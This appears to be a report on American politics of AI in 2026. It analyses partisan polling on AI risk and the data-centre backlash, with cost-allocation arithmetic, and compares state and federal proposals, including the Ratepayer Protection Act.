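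Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor and a Christian, has made a religious argument against slowing AI down. In lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, might win power over the whole world by promising to save people from dangers such as AI. This resembles Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme", though Thiel fears a much worse outcome. Thiel is not a religious leader and has money in AI, but his worry about tyranny is fair to raise about any proposed world authority, which would need limits on its power. His argument does not show that AI is safe, however, because a tyrant could exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one.

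### Whether believers follow their leaders

A pope's statement can work as an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader that people use to form an opinion. American Catholics receive conflicting cues on AI from Leo and from Trump, whom a majority of Catholic voters chose in 2024. About four in five white evangelical voters also chose Trump, but they have no leader equivalent to the pope to give a competing cue. An AP-NORC poll published three days after the press conference found that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but one national percentage cannot show whether Leo changed anyone's mind.

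The best comparison is *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, which appeared in June 2015. That autumn, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that 17% of Americans, and 35% of American Catholics, said Francis had influenced their views on global warming. But people are not very good at judging what changed their minds. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after the encyclical's release and found no general shift in concern. Those who had heard of it were more divided along political lines, and conservative Catholics tended to rate the Pope as less credible on the climate instead of changing their views.

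Leo may have a better chance of persuading Americans about AI than Francis did about climate change. By 2015, Americans had been fighting over climate change along party lines for years, whereas many had not formed a firm opinion about AI when *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared. But each time Trump calls the danger a hoax, he gives Republican Catholics more reason to treat the Pope's warning as a political attack.

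## What voters think, by party

Republican voters worry about AI more than their president does. In the autumn of 2026, majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and thought the technology was developing too fast. Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more about Trump's handling of AI than about the dangers of AI.

### How many Americans fear extinction

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, just after Trump's UN speech, and found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI's growth (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In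 an earlier poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" without calling it likely or a high risk. About three in ten Americans seem to think extinction is a serious prospect, and many more are uneasy about it.

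More people fear misuse of AI than loss of control over it. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents harming humanity. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs.

Few Americans want AI development to continue at its current pace. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

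The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about environmental harm (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

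### Measuring the partisan gap

In Quinnipiac's late-September polling, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This is a partisan gap of 30 percentage points.

The 30-point gap is wide, but most people in both parties are on the same side. The gap would be the same size if 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed a data centre, but politicians from the two parties would then have opposite reasons to act.

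Several polls from earlier in 2026 asked other questions and can be used for comparison. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the answers by party. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked in July how risky people thought AI was for society. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page summary of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken on 15 and 16 September.

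| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Protecting the public interest comes before innovation | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
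| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News, May | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | Quinnipiac, September | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September | 86% | 18% | 68 |

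Republican and Democratic voters barely differ on whether AI carries some risk, though "somewhat risky" is mild enough for almost anyone to accept. They differ more on how serious the danger is and whether the government has done enough, but more than half of Republicans want more regulation. They divide as sharply as they usually do in American politics only on Trump's own performance.

The parties were 36 points apart on approval of Trump's handling of AI, about half the gap in disapproval, because 42% of Republicans were not sure. Another 40% of Republicans approved and 18% disapproved, while 4% of Democrats approved. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, so many of his supporters have evidently not decided whether to follow him on AI. They may also disagree with him without realising it, since 73% of Republicans put safety first but only 42%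 thought that Trump put innovation first.

Gaps between parties have larger margins of error than the headline figures because each party makes up only part of the sample. A poll of 1,000 people might include 350 Democrats and 300 Republicans, which would give the gap a margin of error of about eight points. The difference between gaps of 6 and 7 points is therefore not meaningful. Even a gap of 7 could be due to chance, though the difference between 30 and 68 is too large to be explained that way.

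### Why worry does not decide votes

In the poll Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two. Some may think the danger is far off, or that politicians can do nothing about it. Others may have given the pollster a casual answer that has little influence on what they do.

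Prices worry voters more. Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) reports that inflation was the top personal concern, chosen by 45%. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), another Quinnipiac University poll, surveyed 1,032 registered voters on the same September days and found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. That result is hard to interpret, because a voter can sincerely prefer such a candidate and still vote for the opponent over food prices.

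### How the questions change the answers

People answer questions about data centres differently depending on where the building would go. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports on a New York Times and Siena University poll that asked 1,503 likely voters in early September whether they "in general" supported or opposed building data centres for AI "in the U.S." Overall, 61% were opposed. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 49% in favour and 47% against, while 75% of Democrats were against.

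Republicans were less supportive when Quinnipiac asked about data centres in their own community, with 39% in favour and 55% against. The two polls defined Republicans differently, so the comparison is rough. But the ABC poll asked both questions and also found more opposition to local data centres than to new ones nationally. Some Republicans may therefore support building AI data centres in the US but oppose having one nearby.

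The answers a poll offers also affect its results. The University of Massachusetts let its 1,000 respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed a local data centre, and about a quarter did. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), released on 14 September, reports that 65% were opposed, compared with 72% in Quinnipiac's poll of adults. Republicans were opposed by 52% to 18%.

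Some pollsters publish only net figures, which make the parties look further apart. In August, Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters for the news organisation Heatmap. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* reports that opponents of nearby data centres outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and 43 points among Republicans. The net figures differ by 32 points, but if everybody had taken a side, the share opposed would have differed by only 16, because each point added to opposition would also have been taken from support.

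An undecided option also helps explain why Trump's approval rating on AI varies so much. It was 37% in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 31% in AP-NORC's and 25% among Quinnipiac's registered voters, according to JNS's *Trump approval ties lowest level in Quinnipiac polling*. It was 19% in *Trump and AI*, where 29% of respondents were unsure. His rating is low in all four polls. The UMass researchers found that the share who thought he had handled AI poorly rose by seven points between March and September, to 57%.

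Polls also differ on which party voters trust more on AI, and together they don't show a clear advantage for either. Democrats led by 42% to 29% in a Quinnipiac poll, in which 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In an AP-NORC poll taken on almost the same days, 39% trusted neither party and Democrats led by only 23% to 21%. On data centres, Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times and Siena poll.

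Finally, questions about "safety" and "guardrails" tend to draw agreement because few people oppose safety. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between guardrails and no regulation. In states with competitive Senate races, guardrails won by 81% to 6%, according to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. The question had no option for people who want only light regulation. When the same group asked in June about a "formal review process" for advanced models before release, 68% were in favour, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The samples differ, but more specific proposals usually get less support.

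Quinnipiac asked a better question by including a drawback. It found that 86% of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". However, a slowdown would affect the companies first. Support might fall if the question mentioned a delayed cure for cancer or a smaller pension.

Trump's main argument for developing AI quickly is competition with China. Most Americans think it is important to stay ahead of China, but most favour caution when asked to choose between the two. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought staying ahead of China was important, though the poll does not show how they would weigh that against safety. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful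 development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In the September Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, two thirds put safe use ahead of competition with China.

### Whether leaders are polarising opinion

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people form opinions on complicated subjects by listening to politicians and the media rather than by working through the evidence. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper about attitudes to immigration, reviews the research on these cues from elites. The cues work best when an issue is complex, people know little about it and the cue fits what they already believe.

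Trump's message that the danger from AI is a hoax does not fit what most Republicans already think, but he may still be able to change their minds. AI risk is complex, and few voters know much about it. In an experiment in early 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Republicans about policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Those who were told that he favoured the liberal position were more likely to support it. The experiment did not cover AI, and far fewer of Trump's voters approve of his performance on AI than approve of him in general.

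The closest comparison before and after Trump's "hoax" remark is between two polls that asked about safety and innovation. In May, the gap between the parties on Fox's version of the question was 6 points. The gap was 7 points in *Trump and AI*, whose interviews began the day after Trump told Jensen Huang's audience that "the whole thing is a hoax". The share of Republicans choosing safety fell from 77% to 73%, but the share of Democrats fell by three points too, probably because the second poll had a "not sure" option. Trump's voters had evidently not abandoned safety within two days of the remark, but his UN speech and many of his posts came later.

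The gap between the parties on extinction may have grown. In April 2025, UMass researchers found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). That is a gap of 7 points, compared with 16 in the ABC poll of October 2026. A wider gap would be consistent with Trump's influence, but UMass's "threaten the future" is much weaker than ABC's "high risk of human extinction", so the difference in wording could explain the entire increase.

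Eichen and colleagues also concluded that party made no significant difference to support for strict regulation after adjusting for race, education, income, ideology and other characteristics. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the party difference and weakens that conclusion. Without the adjustments, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

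Republicans were more worried than Democrats in November 2021, when the Pew Research Center asked about the growing use of AI in daily life and 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By 2025 the parties were level at about half each, as Pew's headline *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* indicates. The ABC poll asked a different question, and 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society.

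Between 2021 and 2025, Democrats' views on AI changed much more than Republicans' did. Trump's embrace of AI may have put Democrats off, or they may trust it less when his administration is in charge of it. Either way, he could be polarising opinion without persuading many of his own supporters.

Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that attitudes to data centres had become more negative and more polarised over the previous six months. In that poll, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). Opposition had grown faster among Democrats. These changes came before Trump's "hoax" remark, so it cannot have caused them.

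Republicans also turned against local data centres, despite Trump's encouragement. Heatmap's pollsters found that opposition among all voters rose from 42% to 75% in a year. Trump wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to be "backwards and poor", as TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports. But in the UMass poll, even the strongest supporters of his MAGA movement were more likely to oppose a nearby data centre (42%) than to support one (25%). People seem to give less weight to a trusted leader's view when they can judge the consequences for themselves. They can't do that with a forecast of extinction, so Trump may have more influence on that issue.

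Opposition to data centres also varies by education. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that between December 2025 and July 2026, opposition rose from 52% to 79% among voters with postgraduate degrees, but only from 28% to 37% among those with a high school degree. Zaller's theory would predict a similar pattern, because people who follow politics closely hear more of their leaders' cues. But highly educated voters are also more likely to be Democrats and may know more about local plans, so the pattern does not prove that cues caused the difference.

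Only an experiment could settle whether Trump's "hoax" remark changes Republicans' views on extinction from AI. Researchers could show the remark to a random half of a group of Republicans and then ask the whole group about extinction. To detect a five-point shift reliably, they would need about 1,600 Republicans in each half, several times as many as an ordinary national poll includes.

Trump is most clearly in step with his voters on international cooperation. About six in ten Republicans told Fox that the United States should regulate AI independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries. Fox did the interviews in May, four months before Trump rejected international control at the UN, so his speech expressed a preference Republicans already held. A treaty would therefore divide American voters much more than a domestic law requiring safety tests would.

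### Opinion in other countries

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares German and American surveys on four kinds of moderation of AI output, including moderation for safety and to reduce bias. Supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four. These answers match what the parties' leaders say, so the researchers suggest that people are following their parties. But the surveys cannot rule out the reverse, that people who already want moderation choose parties that agree with them. The surveys covered AI output, such as biased answers, rather than the risk of human extinction.

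In Britain, a YouGov poll in January 2025 found that 60% of adults favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Control AI, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll, so the warning about safety questions applies here too. An American poll later that year for the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, found that 64% wanted superhuman AI never developed, or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable.

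Concern about AI varies by country. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Trust in regulation also varies. In the United States, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while in India 89% trusted theirs.

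## How data centres became an election issue and where the parties stand

American politicians campaigned on AI in 2026 mainly by arguing about data centres, which few voters had heard of two years earlier. By autumn, campaigns had spent $45 million that year on advertisements that mentioned data centres, most of them hostile, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026).

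Opposition to data centres began to affect elections in 2025. *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of that year, more than in all previous quarters since 2023 combined. In November, Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey after promising to protect households from the higher power prices caused by data centres. The largest companies kept building, and *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reports that five of them expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026.

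### From new demand to a household's bill

A large data centre can draw 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes use. That demand can reach other people's bills in four steps:

1. A developer asks the local utility to connect the data centre to the grid.
2. Someone has to provide more power. Some utilities build their own plants, while others buy from a market. PJM, which runs the grid in a region of 13 states, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available, and buyers in the same area all pay the same "capacity" price. If demand grows faster than supply, everybody's price goes up.
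3. The utility builds or strengthens lines and substations to carry the power.
4. The utility recovers its costs, plus a permitted profit, from its customers over decades. State regulators set the rule that divides the total among households, businesses and the largest users.

Politicians call the people and businesses who pay these regulated bills "ratepayers". How much a new data centre costs them depends heavily on the rule in the fourth step. In an invented example, a utility serves a million households, and a new data centre needs lines and substations that add $50 million a year to the utility's costs for 20 years. Once the data centre is running, it uses 20% of the utility's power, households use 40% and other businesses use 40%.

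| Who pays for the upgrade (illustration) | All ratepayers share the cost by use | The data centre pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each household | $20 a year | $0 |
| All households together | $20 million a year | $0 |
| Other businesses | $20 million a year | $0 |
| The data centre | $10 million a year | $50 million a year |

Twenty dollars a year is not much, but ten such projects would cost each household $200.

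Charging the data centre alone protects households only while it stays open. If it closes after five years, the utility still has to collect $750 million, and the remaining customers will have to pay unless the data centre left a deposit or signed a contract that covers early closure.

A data centre can also lower bills by sharing the cost of running the existing grid, which stays about the same when a new customer joins. Suppose households were paying half of the existing grid's $1 billion annual cost, or $500 each. If the data centre paid for its own upgrade and contributed $60 million a year to the existing grid, households would pay half of the remaining $940 million, or $470 each.

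Neither rule deals with the auction price in the second step. Suppose existing customers need 100 units of capacity at $1 each, and a data centre that needs ten more pushes the price up to $1.50. The data centre pays the full $15 for its own capacity, but the other customers pay $150 instead of $100. Only more supply or less demand would bring their cost back down.

### What has happened to actual bills

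In most of the country, data centres do not seem to have raised household bills so far. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, found in February 2026 that electricity rates had been stable in most areas and that data centres had generally not caused increases, according to Journal-News' *Tech companies sign pledge to lower electricity costs* (2026). The exception was parts of PJM's region, where the capacity price rose by 833% in one year, partly because of data centres. Household bills rose by far less, because capacity is only one part of a bill. But PJM told reporters that growing demand, driven largely by data centres, was "resulting in higher bills for all electricity consumers", as WHIO's *Trump, tech leaders sign energy pledge* reports.

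New power lines add to the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and science advocacy group, calculated that customers paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission that utilities built partly for data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Bill to Offset Data Centers' Impact on Energy Costs Introduced* (2026). Some of those lines would have been needed anyway.

A few utilities have shifted costs from households to data centres. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans* reports that an Oregon power company raised data centres' bills by 30% and cut residential costs by 1.3%. That cut saves a household about $2 on a monthly bill of $150.

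From July 2025, Ohio's regulator required data centre developers in the territory of one large utility, AEP Ohio, to back their requests for power with financial commitments, to keep the utility from building for customers who might never come. The requests then fell from 30,000 megawatts to 5,642, according to WCPO's *Will President Trump's 'ratepayer protection pledges' tame rising electric bills*. Texas has a similar problem on a larger scale. In August 2026, the projects waiting for a connection there, about 90% of them data centres, totalled more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the most power the Texas grid has ever delivered at once, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Developers will not build most of these projects, so forecasts based on such lists exaggerate demand. If a utility relies on them, its customers could end up paying for lines that nobody uses.

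### Water, noise, jobs and taxes

Complaints about water are strongest in dry places. In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border, and an environmental group has challenged the permits for wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons. Levy found that farmers and ranchers there were also worried about their water rights. One of them, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, ran for county office as a Republican. A large draw that hardly matters beside the Great Lakes can be serious in a desert, so national averages are a poor measure of the harm. Officials may also lack local figures. In September, the governor of Texas ordered a state agency to act against data centres that had not reported their water use.

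Neighbours also complain of a constant low hum like an air conditioner's, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Unlike power costs, the noise affects only people who live nearby, and distance or better equipment can reduce it.

Data centres create many jobs during construction but few afterwards. In Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio, a developer offered about 1,600 jobs at the peak of construction and 120 permanent ones paying an average of more than $84 an hour. The project would cost $3.6 billion, or $30 million for each permanent job. The council president told Niquette and Cook that 120 jobs did not justify tying up so much industrial land. The short duration of construction jobs matters less to building unions, because their members move from one site to the next. Levy reports that the unions often defend projects at council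 meetings that company executives avoid.

Data centres affect county and state tax revenue differently. Counties can gain a lot of property tax. Effingham County in Georgia, where OpenAI plans a $20 billion data centre, has pledged to use some of the revenue to cut homeowners' taxes. States often lose sales tax, because 38 of them exempt some of what data centres buy. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio suspends data center tax break*. The actual loss was smaller if companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican who had saved the exemption in 2025, stopped offering it to new applicants in 2026, though he still thought the roughly $37 billion of data centre investment that Ohio had attracted in two years was worthwhile.

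### Why the issue splits Republicans

Mainly Republican states have 75% of the data centres under construction and 80% of those that companies are planning, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks the industry. Both shares are higher than the 62% of states (31 of 50) that Trump carried in 2024. Chris Millay, an analyst at the consultancy Greenmantle, told CBS News that such states have more open land, fewer environmental rules and a longer history of accepting large industrial projects. Republican governors therefore have to answer to people living near data centres that their own party's president is promoting.

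Trump wants as many data centres as possible. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big one for the jobs and taxes, though he conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help". At a rally in Ohio he warned that data centres would otherwise "go to China". An American company's project in Ohio is more likely to move to another state than to China, and the state's business groups and unions warned of losing investment to other states when DeWine paused the tax break.

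Trump does accept that households should not pay. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to provide or buy new power for their data centres, cover all the upgrades needed to deliver it, and pay for the power they reserved even if they did not use it. New supply is the right remedy for rising auction prices, so the pledge would fix most of the problem if companies kept it. But it is voluntary, and the developer in Lordstown is not one of the seven.

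Other Republicans have moved away from Trump to different degrees, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida did so earliest. On 7 May he signed a law that stops utilities from passing data centres' costs on to households and small businesses and confirms that local governments may refuse a project, according to his office's announcement on EIN Presswire, *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers*. The state senate had passed it 37 to 0. FOX 13's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers* notes that he had originally wanted stronger legislation. Business groups objected that Florida risked overregulating an industry that already faced high costs. Turner (2026) reports in *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers* that DeSantis was still asking for controls on AI in September, while Trump posted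 that a strong president was the only guardrail it needed.

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, acted more suddenly. On 3 August he ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and the grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals for the largest ones. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was finished, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). He wanted data centres to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they need, and promised to ask legislators to phase out some of their tax breaks. But the August pause did not apply to projects already under construction with an approved connection, those that generate their own power or those outside ERCOT's area, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center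 audit by December* (2026).

Abbott faced an unexpectedly close race when he ordered these pauses. Ten days after he lost it, his office let the environmental permits resume, although ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. The timing suggests that Abbott was responding at least partly to voters. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. Nobody has publicly lifted the pause on grid connections, which matters more to most projects.

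Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, used to talk of turning the Ohio River Valley into the next Silicon Valley. In August he set three conditions for new data centres: free electricity for families nearby, lower property taxes and stricter environmental rules, according to *Vivek Ramaswamy promises free power near Ohio data centers* (Mullick, 2026). He also vowed to halt approvals on his first day in office until legislators passed a law imposing them. The industry could probably afford the free power. If 10,000 nearby households each had electricity bills of $1,800 a year, covering them would cost $18 million a year, which is very little compared with the cost of a $20 billion data centre. But this would not help households further away on the same grid.

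Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales tax break for data centres and to make them criminally liable if they power AI chatbots that endanger children. The liability proposal addresses what AI does, which the other Republican proposals mostly do not. But it is poorly targeted, because a data centre's operator may not know what its customers' chatbots are telling children.

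### Where the Democrats disagree

Democrats are more hostile to data centres than Republicans are, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to stop construction across the country, while others want to let it continue on stricter terms. Climate campaigners tend to favour a halt, while building unions, which are also important to the party, favour stricter terms.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the most far-reaching proposal on 25 March 2026. Their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from starting, continuing or upgrading any AI data centre in the United States. The text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts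 with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computers. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that met several conditions and expressly ended it. Among the conditions are these:

- The government approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the wealth that AI creates, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
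- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and the communities affected can reject them.

No one could finish a data centre until Congress had settled half a dozen of its hardest arguments, so the halt could easily last for years. Daly, of the Associated Press, judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

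The bill would partly address Trump's warning about China by banning exports of computer chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present means nearly every country. Companies could not move their American chips abroad, but China would continue building data centres with its own chips. The bill would slow the most dangerous research by limiting growth in computing power, which developers need to train larger models. It would not end that research, because existing data centres would stay open and developers could still get more out of the chips they have.

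Democratic governors are just as divided. *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that Kathy Hochul of New York, a moderate, ordered the first statewide moratorium in July. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order restricting development on 18 August, after his own proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). In the Common Dreams opinion article *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, campaigners complain that Shapiro's rules still let data centres expand, and that most of the bills Gavin Newsom signed in California do not take effect until 2028. They are equally critical of Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, who had not organised a common position there by early October. Two senior House Democrats, Frank Pallone and Maxine Waters, had backed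 a moratorium by then.

The table shows what politicians from both parties proposed. The entries for candidates in Ohio and Georgia come from CBS News, which found that Democrats and Republicans sounded "nearly identical" on this subject.

| Politician | Proposal | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | | |
| Donald Trump, president | More data centres, with a voluntary pledge by companies to pay for their own power | March |
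| Ron DeSantis, governor of Florida | Law making large data centres pay their full costs and letting communities refuse them | May |
| Greg Abbott, governor of Texas | Pause on large grid connections, then on environmental permits | August and September |
| Vivek Ramaswamy, candidate for governor of Ohio | Free electricity for neighbours; halt on approvals until that is law | From August |
| Ken Paxton, Senate candidate in Texas | End of the sales tax break; criminal liability over chatbots that endanger children | By autumn |
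| Rick Jackson, candidate for governor of Georgia | Decision left to local officials | By autumn |
| **Democrats and allies** | | |
| Bernie Sanders, senator for Vermont | National moratorium until Congress passes AI safeguards | March |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, representative from New York | House version of the same bill | June |
| Kathy Hochul, governor of New York | One-year ban on large data centres | July |
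| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Restrictions on development, without a halt | August |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | New regulations, most of them starting in 2028 | By October |
| Amy Acton, candidate for governor of Ohio | Conditional moratorium passed by the legislature | By autumn |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms, candidate for governor of Georgia | Temporary moratorium on construction | By autumn |

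Party affiliation predicts these positions poorly. In Ohio, the Republican promised to halt approvals by his own order, while the Democrat asked legislators to act. Shapiro's position is closer to DeSantis's than to Sanders's. Trump's position is unusual even in his own party, although Jackson supported him in Georgia.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In September, Congress had a chance to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a modest measure that nearly all members of both parties supported in principle. It would have turned part of Trump's pledge into a federal standard for charging data centres. Its House sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat.

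The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), applies to new data centre customers that need 100 megawatts or more at one site. Under the standard, a utility would charge such a customer the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant, line or other upgrade needed to serve it, even if the customer later left. The utility would also have to get a financial guarantee or a contribution before building. In the earlier illustration, the data centre would pay the whole $50 million a year and could not leave other customers with the rest of the debt.

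But the Act would have required state regulators only to consider this standard, not to adopt it. They would have had one year to begin considering it and two years to reach a decision. Regulators who had already considered something similar for a utility would not have had to do so again. Jon Husted, the Act's main champion in the Senate, represents Ohio, which already has such a rule for AEP Ohio, so the Act might have changed little for many households there.

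This is why Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, called the bill "toothless" and a "fraud". Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said he would like to do more but thought it was better than nothing, and his Republican colleague Thom Tillis of North Carolina accepted that it would not accomplish much, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign*. Tillis also thought the bill would probably help Husted. Husted was in a close race, and his opponent's advertisements called him the "face of data centers".

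The sponsors' best defence is that states, not Congress, have traditionally set household rates. Requiring regulators to consider a standard leaves that power with the states, but still makes them hold a public process in which consumer groups can argue for the standard. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, called the bill a "baseline standard" (Quartz, 2026), while Castor defended it as a matter of fairness. Husted made a more practical argument, telling reporters that his bill was "the only game in town" before the election, according to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

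Technology companies had a different objection, which was that the bill singled them out. The original bill covered any project that needed 100 megawatts, but the committee narrowed it to data centres in July, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The companies have long said that regulators should treat them like other large users of power. They have a point, since a steelworks that needs a new line costs other ratepayers as much as a data centre that needs the same line.

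The committee approved the bill by 52 votes to 0 on 21 July (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026), and the full House passed it by 417 to 3 in September. In the Senate, Husted tried on 17 September to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can prevent. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and offered his own bill, which Ohio's other senator, Bernie Moreno, blocked (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). On 30 September the Ratepayer Protection Act got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to proceed. Only four Democrats supported it, two of them from Georgia, where candidates had spent more on advertisements about data centres than in any other state. The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of wanting to "deny Republicans another win in an election year" (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection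 bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026).

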